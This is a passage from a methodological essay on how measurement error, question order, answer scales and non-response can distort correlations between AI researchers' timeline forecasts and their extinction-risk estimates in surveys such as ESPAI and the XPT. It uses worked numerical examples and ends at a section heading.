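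ESPAI has some of the data needed to estimate how reliable its risk answers are. Every respondent got one of the three extinction questions and the question about how good or bad HLMI would be. The correlation between the two answers would give a rough idea of how consistently people report risk, although the questions aren't identical. With a reliability estimate for each question, a researcher can reverse the formula. An observed correlation of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.5 imply a true correlation of 0.60, but if the reliabilities are really 0.7, the true correlation is 0.43. Because the corrected figure is only as accurate as the reliability estimates, it's best to report the uncorrected figure with it.

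### People who write high numbers everywhere

The Forecasting Research Institute noted that XPT participants' estimates for different threats tended to rise together. Habits in writing small probabilities may explain this. Suppose people's real opinions about two risks are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, and each person's writing habit shifts both answers by the same amount, which has a variance of 0.5 across people. The covariance is then 0.5 and the variance of each answer is 1.5, which gives a correlation of 0.33 that a larger sample doesn't reduce.

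The same habit can create a correlation between timelines and risk when a survey asks for both as percentages. Someone who writes high numbers will give a high chance of HLMI by 2050 and a high chance of extinction, and will appear to believe that AI is both near and dangerous.

Answering 50% to mean "I have no idea" is particularly damaging because it can create a correlation between otherwise unrelated answers. Suppose 90 of 100 people give unrelated answers to two questions, averaging 20% for the chance of HLMI by some date and 10% for the risk, with a standard deviation of 15 points on each. The other ten don't know and answer 50% to both. The mixing formula gives an added covariance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 30 × 40 = 108, and the correlation across all 100 people is 0.34. Using ranks helps only a little, because these ten people rank near the top on both questions. A plot would show them as a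 cluster at exactly 50% on both questions, and the researcher could then check whether the correlation remains without them.

Respondents can't write high numbers everywhere in ESPAI's question about the effects of HLMI, because the probabilities of its five outcomes must add up to 100%. But the fixed total also means that raising one answer requires lowering others, and five equally variable answers with a fixed total have an average pairwise correlation of -0.25. A correlation of that size between "extremely good" and "extremely bad" would therefore not be evidence that respondents divide into optimists and pessimists.

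Questions about unrelated risks can show how much of a correlation comes from habit. The XPT asked about natural catastrophes as well as AI, and someone's view of volcanoes and asteroids should have nothing to do with when they expect advanced AI. Suppose that the chance of HLMI by 2050 has a correlation of 0.40 with AI risk, and that each of these has a correlation of 0.50 with natural risk. The correlation that remains among people with the same natural-risk estimate, called a partial correlation, is

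(0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.20

This adjustment removes half of the original correlation. It can remove too little, because a single question about natural risk is a noisy measure of someone's habits in answering. It can also remove too much, because a person who thinks civilization is fragile has a good reason to give higher estimates for every kind of catastrophe, and the adjustment removes the effect of that belief too. A better control would ask about something that doesn't depend on how well humanity copes, such as the chance of a very large volcanic eruption by 2100.

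The XPT gives some indirect evidence on who is likely to have such habits. Members of the public who made more accurate short-range forecasts tended to give lower estimates across existential risks, as you would expect if some people write numbers that are too high whatever the question. Among the experts, accuracy had no meaningful relationship with long-range risk estimates, so the habit may be weaker among them.

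### When a risk estimate already contains a timeline

If we ignore other routes to disaster, a risk estimate with a deadline is the chance of advanced AI by that deadline multiplied by the conditional risk. The estimate will therefore be correlated with timelines even if every respondent reads the question correctly and answers carefully, and we can calculate how strong that correlation would be across a whole survey.

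Suppose that people's chances of advanced AI by 2100 average 60%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Their conditional risks average 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and are unrelated to the chances of AI. Call the ratio of the standard deviation to the average *a* for the chance of AI (here 0.5) and *c* for the conditional risk (here 1). The correlation between the chance of AI by 2100 and the risk by 2100 is then

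r = a / √(a² + c² + a²c²) = 0.41

The correlation between timelines and dated risk would be stronger if people agreed more about how dangerous advanced AI is. Halving the standard deviation of the conditional risk raises the correlation to 0.67, and it would be 1 if everyone gave the same conditional risk.

The size of the effect depends on the deadline. If nearly everyone thinks advanced AI will arrive before the deadline, people's timelines can have little effect on their risk estimates. ESPAI's deadline is a generous 100 years. By Adamczewski's figures, the combined forecast for HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, so respondents in 2023 as a group gave it slightly more than an 80% chance of arriving within 100 years. If they accounted for the deadline by multiplying their extinction estimates by the chance that HLMI arrives in time, the average estimate should have fallen by at most about a fifth,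 from 16.2% to 13%. The actual average was 14.4%, which, with these sample sizes, is consistent with both a reduction of a fifth and no reduction.

The shorter a question's deadline, the more the answers can depend on when people expect advanced AI to arrive. In the XPT, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction from AI was 200 times the median superforecaster's for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. We would expect some of that narrowing if the groups disagree about when advanced AI will arrive as well as about how dangerous it will be. Someone who looked only at the 2030 estimates could easily mistake a disagreement about timing for one about danger.

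ESPAI's question about the effects of HLMI avoids the problem because it is conditional. Its five-way split probably lowered the answers, but a low average doesn't rule the question out for studying correlations. In 2023, 2,704 people answered it, so a researcher could pair it with nearly all of the 1,714 usable timelines for HLMI. A correlation between the two could still come from writing habits, but not from multiplication. If a researcher could rule out those habits, the correlation would suggest that people who expect HLMI sooner really think it more dangerous.

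Dividing a dated risk by the person's stated chance of AI introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose two people both believe AI has a 60% chance and put the dated risk at 6%, but one carelessly writes 50% for the chance of AI and the other writes 75%. Dividing gives conditional risks of 12% and 8%, so the person who seems to think AI less likely also seems to think it more dangerous. Across a whole sample, random errors like these would hide a real link or even reverse it.

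### Percentages or orders of magnitude

Even perfectly reported beliefs can give different correlations, depending on how we measure the distance between answers. On an ordinary scale, 0.0001% and 1% are practically the same, and 50% and 60% are far apart. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, 0.0001% and 1% are four steps apart, while 50% and 60% are less than a tenth of a step apart.

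This choice matters a great deal in the XPT. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, and some gave exactly zero. The 29 AI experts' estimates were less spread out, with all but two between roughly 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

These five invented people have a smaller but similar range of views.

| Respondent | Chance of HLMI by 2050 | Risk estimate |
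|---|---|---|
| Faye | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Gus | 30% | 0.01% |
| Hana | 50% | 0.4% |
| Ivan | 70% | 5% |
| Jo | 40% | 60% |

On the ordinary scale the correlation is 0.07, because Jo's risk estimate is so far from the others that it dominates the calculation, and Jo's chance of HLMI is exactly average. On the logarithmic scale it is 0.77, because the first four people's risk estimates rise steeply with their chances of HLMI.

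Adamczewski describes the same problem with averages. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and the average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so a tenfold difference in the lower answer barely changes the result. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. He points out that this sensitivity is an advantage only if the extreme answers should be taken at face value.

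Rounding is the main reason to doubt that they do. Rounding to the nearest 5% hardly matters on the ordinary scale when the standard deviation is 23 points, but rounding a small risk down to zero is a serious problem on the logarithmic scale, because zero has no logarithm and the researcher has to substitute another number. The next table shows what happens if Hana, who believes the risk is 0.4%, rounds it to 0%.

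| Treatment of the answers | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana's real belief, 0.4% | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Hana's 0% replaced by 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Hana's 0% replaced by 1 in a quadrillion | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Every answer below 0.1% raised to 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

An arbitrary choice about one rounded answer can remove the whole correlation on the logarithmic scale. Using ranks doesn't help much here, although it usually protects against extreme values, because the rounding moves Hana from the middle of the list to the bottom. AI Impacts suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers in ESPAI stand for tiny fractions of a percent. It correctly says that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean, but those answers could matter more than any others for a correlation on a logarithmic scale.

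Timeline answers also contain many zeros. According to Adamczewski's table, at least half of the people asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years answered 0%, so a logarithmic scale does not work for that question.

Raising every very low answer to a common floor, as in the last row, treats someone who writes 0% the same as someone who writes 0.0001%. The researcher still has to use judgment in choosing the floor, and Adamczewski rejects a similar method for ESPAI's headline forecast because the result depends so heavily on the limit chosen. For a correlation, the researcher can report results for several floors. In this example, with Hana's answer rounded, a floor of 0.01% gives a correlation of 0.50 on the logarithmic scale, close to the 0.44 in the table.

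The ordinary scale suits testing whether people who think disaster is quite likely have unusual timelines, while the logarithmic scale suits testing whether timelines differ between people who say one in a thousand and people who say one in a million. Researchers who report that "timelines and risk are correlated" should state which scale they mean. If the correlation appears on only one scale, a plot will usually show whether a few very high or very low estimates produce it.

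### Asking about each belief in two formats

A single survey design can deal with mixed formats, random misreading and writing habits. The researcher measures each belief in two formats that are as different as possible. For timelines, these could be the percentage chance of HLMI by 2050 and the year when the chance reaches 50%. For risk, they could be a percentage and odds of "1 in X". Everyone answers in both formats, in random order and some weeks apart, so that they can't simply convert their earlier answers.

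The researcher then calculates a separate correlation for each pair of formats. If people with early timelines really see more risk, the correlation should appear in every pair. If it comes from a habit of writing high percentages, it should appear only when both answers are percentages.

The next table gives the expected results in an invented population. Half of the variance in every answer comes from belief, a quarter from writing habits and a quarter from random error. Each person has the same habit for both percentage questions, but it doesn't carry over to questions answered in years or odds. Positive numbers mean that earlier timelines go with higher risk.

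| Answers compared | If the true correlation is 0.40 | If the beliefs are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline as a percentage, risk as a percentage | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Timeline as a year, risk as a percentage | 0.20 | 0 |
| Timeline as a percentage, risk as odds | 0.20 | 0 |
| Timeline as a year, risk as odds | 0.20 | 0 |
| Same belief in both formats | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A survey that used only percentages would show a correlation in both populations. Comparing formats shows that the correlation is real in one population and an artefact in the other. The last row also gives the reliability, which lets us correct for random error. Dividing 0.20 by 0.50 gives the true correlation of 0.40.

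The design works only if the formats don't share their errors. Someone who misunderstands what HLMI means will make the same mistake in both, which will make the reliability look higher than it is. People may also change their minds between sessions, which would make it look lower.

ESPAI already has half of this design, with timelines in two formats but risk only as a percentage. With the 2023 data, a researcher could calculate the correlation between timelines and conditional risk separately for the fixed-years group and the fixed-probabilities group. A correlation that appeared only in the fixed-years group would suggest an effect of people's habits in writing percentages. If earlier dates went with higher risk in both groups, those habits could not fully explain the correlation.

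## Can the order of questions tie answers together?

A researcher who has just estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive may answer a question about risk differently from a colleague who gets the risk question first. If people adjust their second answer to fit their first, the order of the questions can create a correlation between the answers without changing the average of either.

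The pull doesn't have to be strong. Suppose timelines and risk estimates are unrelated, but people who answer the timeline question first then raise their risk estimate by *w* standard deviations for every standard deviation by which their date is early, and lower it in the same way if their date is late. Counting early dates with high risk as positive, the correlation becomes

r = w / √(1 + w²)

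Risk estimates in ESPAI have a standard deviation of about 23 points. If *w* is 0.2, someone whose date is one standard deviation early adds about five points to their risk estimate, and the correlation is 0.20.

### How an earlier question changes a later answer

People rarely consider everything relevant to a broad question. According to *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (Schwarz and Strack, 1999), people stop searching once they have enough in mind to feel reasonably sure, and whatever they used for the previous question comes to mind easily. Someone who has just said that HLMI is ten years away may judge the risk by how little time is left to prepare. Without the timeline question, the same person might have thought about how easy today's systems are to control.

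An earlier answer can also serve as an anchor. *Anchoring and Adjusting in Questionnaire Responses* (Gehlbach and Barge, 2012) suggests that people start from the answer they have just given and adjust it only until it seems good enough, so their next answer ends up too close to the first. This requires that the two questions look alike and that people are unsure of the answer. Two questions asking for percentages about the distant future of AI meet both conditions, while a question asking for a year provides less of an anchor for one asking for a percentage.

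People may also want to look consistent. Gehlbach and Barge describe a Cold War experiment that randomized the order of two questions, one about letting communist reporters into the United States and the other about letting American reporters into the Soviet Union. People were more willing to admit communist reporters if they had first supported the same access for Americans. In an AI survey, someone who has just called a catastrophe an "extreme concern" may be reluctant to put its probability at zero.

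An earlier question can also make answers less correlated. In conversation we try not to repeat ourselves, so a person who has just described their marriage may take "How is your life?" to mean the rest of their life. If people likewise exclude what they have already said when they answer a question about AI risk, the order of questions could hide a real correlation.

### The dating experiment and its successors

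The best-known demonstration is *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987), a working paper published the next year as *Priming and communication*. The researchers asked University of Illinois students how often they went on dates and how happy they were with life in general. When the happiness question came first, the correlation between the answers was -0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero in a group of 60. When the dating question came first, it was 0.66. The average answers did not change significantly, so a researcher who checked only the averages would have missed the effect of order.

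A third group also got the dating question first, but after an introduction that presented both questions as about well-being. In this group the correlation was only 0.15. Strack and colleagues concluded that the introduction led students to leave dating out of their answer about life in general, because they had already covered it.

Schwarz and Strack describe a similar experiment from 1991 about marriage. The correlation between satisfaction with marriage and satisfaction with life was 0.32 when the question about life came first and 0.67 when the question about marriage came first. When people answered questions about work, leisure and marriage before the one about life, the correlation rose only to 0.46, presumably because they were then thinking about more than their marriage.

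Larger studies give reason to doubt effects of this size. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the 1991 experiment with 7,460 people, asking about relationships instead of marriage, and found a slightly weaker correlation when the relationship question came first. Most participants had done other tasks beforehand, which might explain the result, but among the 470 who got these questions at the start of the session, the correlation was the same in both orders. The replication did not test the dating question.

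Schimmack and Oishi had already pooled the earlier experiments in a 2005 meta-analysis. In *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*, a later post on his blog Replication Index, Schimmack says that other researchers had found much weaker effects than Strack and Schwarz, many hard to distinguish from chance. Small experiments also tended to report larger effects than big ones, which suggests that unsuccessful experiments often went unpublished. After he corrected for this, the estimated effect was close to zero. Schimmack is a party to this dispute, but the result from Many Labs 2 is consistent with his conclusion.

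However, *Question order sensitivity of subjective well-being measures* (2016) reports a large effect in a web experiment with 648 people. The correlation between health and life satisfaction was 0.31 when the life satisfaction question came first and 0.64 when the health question did. It was 0.51 when the researchers separated the two questions, so the first order appears to have weakened the correlation and the second to have strengthened it.

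| Narrow question, paired with one about life in general | People | General question first | Narrow question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often students date | 120 | -0.12 | 0.66 |
| How happy students are with their dating | 120 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Marriage, 1991 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Relationship, Many Labs 2 | 7,460 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Relationship, Many Labs 2, start of session only | 470 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
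| Health, 2016 | 648 (including the group with the questions apart) | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The jump from -0.12 to 0.66 is therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of question order. But given the health experiment, researchers can't safely assume that order has no effect on answers about a new topic such as AI.

A stronger correlation isn't necessarily less accurate. Angelini, Bertoni and Corazzini also found that asking about particular areas of life first strengthened the link between those answers and overall satisfaction, and they interpret this as an improvement in the answers. Similarly, someone who has just estimated when HLMI will arrive may allow for that date more carefully when estimating the risk by 2100. The resulting correlation would reflect what people believe after connecting the two topics, which may differ from what they believed when they opened the survey.

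### Questions next to each other

The distance between two questions can also affect how strongly their answers are associated. *An Experimental Comparison of Clustered and Scattered Scale Items* (Smith, 1983) used a national American survey to compare answers to gloomy statements placed together with answers to the same statements placed at least 26 questions apart. Two of the statements were that it is hardly fair to bring a child into the world and that most public officials don't care about the average man. Their association (measured by gamma, which also runs from -1 to 1) was 0.62 when they were together and 0.47 when they were apart. Most earlier experiments had found no such effect, and Smith suspected that some of them had not separated the questions enough.

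Gehlbach and Barge found a similar difference among 172 teachers and trainee teachers. Pairs of similar questions had a median correlation of 0.50 when adjacent and 0.39 when separated. In a second experiment, with 506 university alumni, the figures were 0.51 and 0.40. Neighboring questions also correlated more strongly than others in the same block. If the difference arose only because staying on one topic helps people remember more about it, all the questions in a block should benefit equally.

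The effect doesn't always appear. *Proximity of Items Does Not Necessarily Affect Their Correlation* reports two studies, with 742 and 205 people, in which each person answered a personality questionnaire in a different random order. Answers to neighboring questions were no more strongly correlated than answers to distant ones. People may know their own personalities well enough not to need an anchor, and if so, forecasts about AI would be more vulnerable to the effect. But the questions in these studies covered similar things and used similar answer scales. Questions about AI timelines and risk are less alike, which should make the effect weaker.

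Grouping questions by topic may also make the topics look more separate than they are. When Gehlbach and Barge's alumni answered questions in blocks, their scores had a median correlation of 0.35 with related measures elsewhere in the survey, compared with 0.50 when the questions were mixed. The teachers showed no difference. *Discriminant Validity Where There Should Be None* reports that splitting a questionnaire about a single trait into two blocks, with unrelated questions between them, made the answers look as though they measured two traits. An AI survey with one block about timelines and another about risk could understate the link between them for the same reason.

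### What ESPAI respondents had already read

None of these experiments asked about AI, and there is little evidence on order effects in AI surveys. ESPAI's random assignment of questions helps, because AI Impacts varied what people had read before they reached the questions about extinction.

| Position in the 2023 survey | Question | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any mention of extinction | How much concern each of 11 AI scenarios deserves | About half (1,345 answered) |
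| Third page | How good or bad HLMI would be, with human extinction as an example of "extremely bad" | Everyone |
| End, before demographics | One of three questions about the chance of extinction | Everyone |

AI Impacts mentions the early scenario questions in reply to critics who think a focus on extinction might have driven unconcerned people away. It describes the scenarios as everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality. Most of them are, but the 11 scenarios listed by Grace and colleagues also include dangerous groups making engineered viruses and a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right". About half of the respondents had therefore thought about AI catastrophes before they reached the question about HLMI's effects. This could have made extinction easier to imagine, or made it seem remote compared with deepfakes, which 86% considered a substantial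 or extreme concern.

The extinction question came last, so everyone had already given their timeline. The data therefore can't show what the correlation would be if people estimated extinction risk first.

Grace and colleagues do not report whether reading about the scenarios changes the correlation between timelines and the risk from HLMI, but the public data should make it possible to check, since only people who saw the scenarios will have ratings for them. With 1,714 usable HLMI timelines, each group would have about 850 people, enough to distinguish a difference of more than about 0.10 between the correlations from chance. This comparison would easily detect an effect as large as the one in the health experiment, but could miss one the size of Gehlbach and Barge's.

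The order of the questions also makes it harder to estimate how reliable the risk answers are. Each person gave one estimate on the third page and another at the end. The correlation between the two will overstate reliability if people remember their first estimate and try to match it, and understate it if they assume that the second question must be about something new. In one of Strack and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between happiness and satisfaction with life was 0.91 among 20 students who got the questions without an introduction, and 0.59 among 20 whose introduction presented happiness and satisfaction as two aspects of well-being.

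Schwarz and Strack would expect question order to matter less for people who already have the topic on their minds, such as safety researchers. Few ESPAI respondents fit that description. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. But thinking about a topic often may not reduce the effect of order. In the health experiment, order made more difference to people with chronic conditions, who presumably think about their health more than most.

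### Before and after a persuasive passage

Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements about AI, read a short passage, and then rate the same statements again. Qualtrics, the survey software, randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

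A correlation meant to describe what experts believe should use the first ratings, because after people read the passage, differences in how persuadable they are can link answers that were previously unrelated. Suppose ratings of "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" are uncorrelated at first. Half the respondents then find their passage convincing and move one point toward concern on both statements, while the others don't move. If the first ratings are as spread out as Field's, the correlation becomes -0.16. This change would only show that some people had just read something they found convincing, but it would look like evidence of a coherent worldview.

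Field uses the first ratings when he reports how many people agree with each statement. He doesn't specify in the caption to his network of correlations which ratings he used. The second ratings are still useful for measuring persuasion, especially when compared with ratings from the group that read the *WIRED* article.

Even the first ratings came after other questions. Field began by asking how familiar people were with terms such as "instrumental convergence" and "coherent extrapolated volition", and he reports that the least familiar respondents were also the least concerned. This link may exist regardless of order, but asking about the terms first could strengthen it. People who have just admitted that they don't know the terms may feel less qualified to express alarm, while those who know them have just been reminded of the arguments. Asking a random half of respondents about the terms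 last would show how much of the link depends on question order.

The nine statements also share an answer scale, and some are skeptical while others express worry. *The proximity effect* (Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert, 2009) found in a study of 3,114 people that statements pointing the same way correlate more strongly when they are close together, while opposing statements correlate more negatively when they are far apart. Field's format could therefore overstate the correlations among the skeptical statements and understate the negative correlations between skeptical and worried ones.

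### A randomized test for AI surveys

To measure these effects directly, a researcher could randomly divide AI experts into four groups. The first gives a timeline and then immediately a conditional risk estimate, and the second answers the same questions in the opposite order. The third answers the two questions at least 25 questions apart, with half the group using each order. The fourth answers them in separate sessions several weeks apart. Within each group, a random half gives the timeline as a percentage and the rest give a year.

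If the correlation is about the same in all four groups, order and distance didn't create it. If it is strong only when the questions are adjacent, respondents are probably carrying over either considerations or a number from the earlier question. A number would matter mostly when both answers are percentages, while considerations should matter in either format. If the correlation remains after 25 intervening questions but disappears when the two questions are asked in separate sessions, people may be remembering their first answer and trying to be consistent with it.

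About 85 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the two question orders in the health experiment. Reliably distinguishing a correlation of 0.20 from one of 0.30 would take about 1,400 per group, so even a survey as large as ESPAI's 2023 round could compare only two groups that precisely. The most useful comparison would be between people asked about timelines first and people asked about risk first. AI Impacts could make this comparison without adding a question, by asking a random half of its respondents the extinction question before the timeline question.

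## Who answers, and can that create or hide a correlation?

AI Impacts can randomize which question a respondent sees first, but not who responds. In 2023, 85% of the researchers it reached did not respond. If their views differ from respondents' views, the results contain non-response bias. Arguments about this bias have mostly concerned averages, especially ESPAI's median risk estimate of 5%. But who answers can also create or hide a correlation between two beliefs, sometimes without distorting the average of either.

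### Response rates and what they count

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Field's 111 respondents were about 10% of those he invited, which implies roughly 1,100 invitations.

The largest survey has the lowest response rate. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the rate for the same survey at 4%, which counts only the people whose answers the researchers analyzed.

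| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | Share of 18,459 | O'Donovan and colleagues | Share of 99,516 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 17.7% | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Reached the end | 2,650 | 14.4% | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Counted in the results | 2,778 | 15.0% | 4,260 | 4.3% |

ESPAI's results include people who stopped partway, while O'Donovan and colleagues kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. Their count of 99,516 addresses also includes any that didn't work. If 8% of the addresses failed, as in ESPAI, the lowest response rate would rise only to 4.7%.

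ESPAI's response rate is ordinary for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite a review of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Among other surveys of AI researchers, 524 of 2,652 people (20%) answered one from 2019, and 327 of 6,323 (5%) answered a 2022 survey of computational linguists.

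### What a low response rate allows

When Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called lilly objected that a 15% response rate leaves too much room for bias. Medical journals such as *JAMA*, lilly noted, ask for more than 60%. How far an average is off depends on two things:

error in the average = share who didn't respond × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

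ESPAI's mean extinction estimate was 16.2%. If nonrespondents would have averaged 10%, the mean for everyone invited would be 10.9%. If they would also have averaged 16.2%, nonresponse caused no error, and this would be true even if only 1% had responded. A survey with a 60% response rate would have the same error as in the first case if respondents and nonrespondents differed by 13 points instead of 6.

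A low response rate leaves the views of researchers as a whole very uncertain. In ESPAI, 47% of those who answered this question gave at least a 10% chance. If we assume nothing about the researchers who didn't answer, the share among all researchers could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. With a 60% response rate, the range would be 28% to 68%. Correlations are just as uncertain. If half of all researchers hold each of two beliefs and the sample shows no correlation between them, the correlation among all researchers could still be 0.85 or -0.85.

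The gap can be large when people know the topic and choose to come because of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean risk of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% in ESPAI on nearly the same question. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the Harvard question also differed slightly in wording and answer format, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

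The same uncertainty affects apparent trends. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may well have become more worried since then, but the two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the percentages alone don't establish that.

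### Correct averages and a false correlation

Suppose half of all AI researchers have short timelines and half think the risk is high, and the two beliefs are unrelated. Each of the four combinations then makes up a quarter of the population. The table shows four response patterns, each with an overall response rate of 15%.

| Who responds more | Short, high | Short, low | Long, high | Long, low | Sample share with each belief | Correlation |
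|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with matching pairs (short and high, or long and low) | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% | +0.33 |
| People with either belief | 18% | 18% | 18% | 6% | 60% | -0.25 |
| Only people with both beliefs | 24% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 60% | +0.17 |
| Each belief doubles the rate | 26.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67% | 0 |

If there are 1,000 researchers of each kind, the first pattern produces 600 responses. Half of the respondents have short timelines and half think the risk is high, as in the population. But 200 of the 300 with short timelines think the risk is high, compared with 100 of the 300 with long timelines. Because the two beliefs are equally common in the sample, the correlation equals the difference between those shares, 67% minus 33%, or about 0.33.

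If the public argument about AI has two recognizable sides, people on either side might be more likely to answer a survey. Someone who thinks AI is near and dangerous has a position to defend, and so does someone who thinks it is distant and harmless. A person who expects it soon but isn't worried may feel less need to answer.

With the second pattern, either short timelines or a belief that the risk is high is enough to make the survey interesting, and people with neither belief mostly ignore it. A respondent with long timelines therefore probably answered because they think the risk is high, which produces a negative correlation between the two beliefs among respondents (Berkson's paradox). The same response rates can also hide a real link, and would reduce a true correlation of 0.33 to 0.07.

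The last pattern biases the averages more than any other, yet the correlation remains exactly zero. Whether response rates distort the link depends on this ratio:

(rate for people with both beliefs × rate for people with neither) / (rate for short timelines only × rate for high risk only)

If the ratio is 1, unrelated beliefs stay unrelated in the sample. A ratio above 1 creates a positive correlation, and a ratio below 1 creates a negative one. The ratios in the four rows are 4, 1/3, 2 and 1.

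People who distrust ESPAI's risk estimates usually suspect that skeptics stay away or that worried people are especially keen to take part. If skeptics have long timelines and low risk estimates, and worried people have short timelines and high ones, these suspicions correspond to the second and third rows. Both would raise the shares with short timelines and with high risk estimates from 50% to 60%, but the survey would understate the correlation between the two beliefs if skeptics stay away and overstate it if worried people are overrepresented.

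### Samples with too little or too much variety

Selection can also change a correlation by making a sample more or less varied than the population. Let *r* be the true correlation between timelines and risk, and let *u* be the standard deviation of timelines in the sample divided by their standard deviation in the population.

To see what happens, rescale both answers so that each has a standard deviation of 1 in the population. The line that best predicts risk from timelines then has slope *r*, and the variance it leaves unexplained is 1 − r². If people decide whether to respond only on the basis of their timelines, neither of those changes. But the variance of timelines in the sample is now u², so the covariance is ru² and the variance of risk is r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation in the sample:

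r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.28 if the sample has half the population's spread, and as 0.76 if it has twice the spread. A true correlation of zero stays zero whatever the spread, so a difference in spread can inflate or weaken a correlation but can't create one.

The formula assumes that whether people respond depends on only one of the two answers, that the relationship between the answers is a straight line, and that answers scatter equally around that line everywhere. The last assumption is doubtful for AI risk. People who expect HLMI in a century may nearly all give low risk estimates, while people who expect it in five years may give anything from 1% to 90%. Using the formula to correct a result also requires knowing how much views vary in the whole population, which is usually unknown.

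Ordinary non-response probably doesn't change the spread much. Suppose timelines follow a bell curve, and people more than one standard deviation from the average respond at twice the rate of everyone else. The spread among respondents is then 1.17 times the population's, and a correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.56. If those people respond at half the rate of everyone else, the correlation becomes 0.44. Larger distortions are more likely when researchers recruit from one community, such as AI safety, which can make *u* much smaller than 1. They are also more likely when researchers choose panelists from opposing camps, which can make *u* much larger than 1.

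### Did people know what ESPAI was about?

AI Impacts tried to stop opinions about risk from affecting who took part. It wrote individually to every author it could reach from six leading venues and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid $50 or the equivalent in gift cards or donations for about 16 minutes' work. In a pilot, it offered the money to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. It decided to pay everyone because the first group responded at a substantially higher rate.

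Payment reduces bias if it brings in people who wouldn't have responded out of interest in the topic alone. It may do less to attract people with high salaries, which could be one reason researchers working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

The invitation did name the organizers and link to earlier rounds of the survey. In 2022, AI Impacts had tried different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about extinction. Response rates before reminders were 8–9% with every combination. That is mildly reassuring, but AI Impacts says it wasn't a careful experiment. A logo could also attract some people and put off others without changing the overall response rate.

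Some researchers refuse to take these surveys because they object to the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. A decade earlier, a conference speaker had refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling it "such a biased questionnaire".

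Two other critics in the article offer weaker evidence of non-response bias. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because he found the extinction scenarios vague. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey therefore attracted junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard".

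O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions at all. They instead asked an open question about what worries people most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict ESPAI's median, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misuse. Their survey had a lower response rate than ESPAI and didn't pay respondents, so we can't learn much from it about whom ESPAI missed.

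AI Impacts mentions a very small informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 it also gave people a link to explain why they weren't taking part. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned fearing consequences of this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI progress.

If the 10% figure is right, about 1,570 people invited in 2023 refused for such reasons. Suppose that all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The share of researchers who give it at least 5% would then fall from 58% to 53%, so the median would still be 5%. If the refusers all had long timelines and low risk estimates, removing that many people from the population in the earlier example would produce a correlation of -0.10. Refusals on this scale would therefore hide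 a small part of any package rather than create one.

### People who left early

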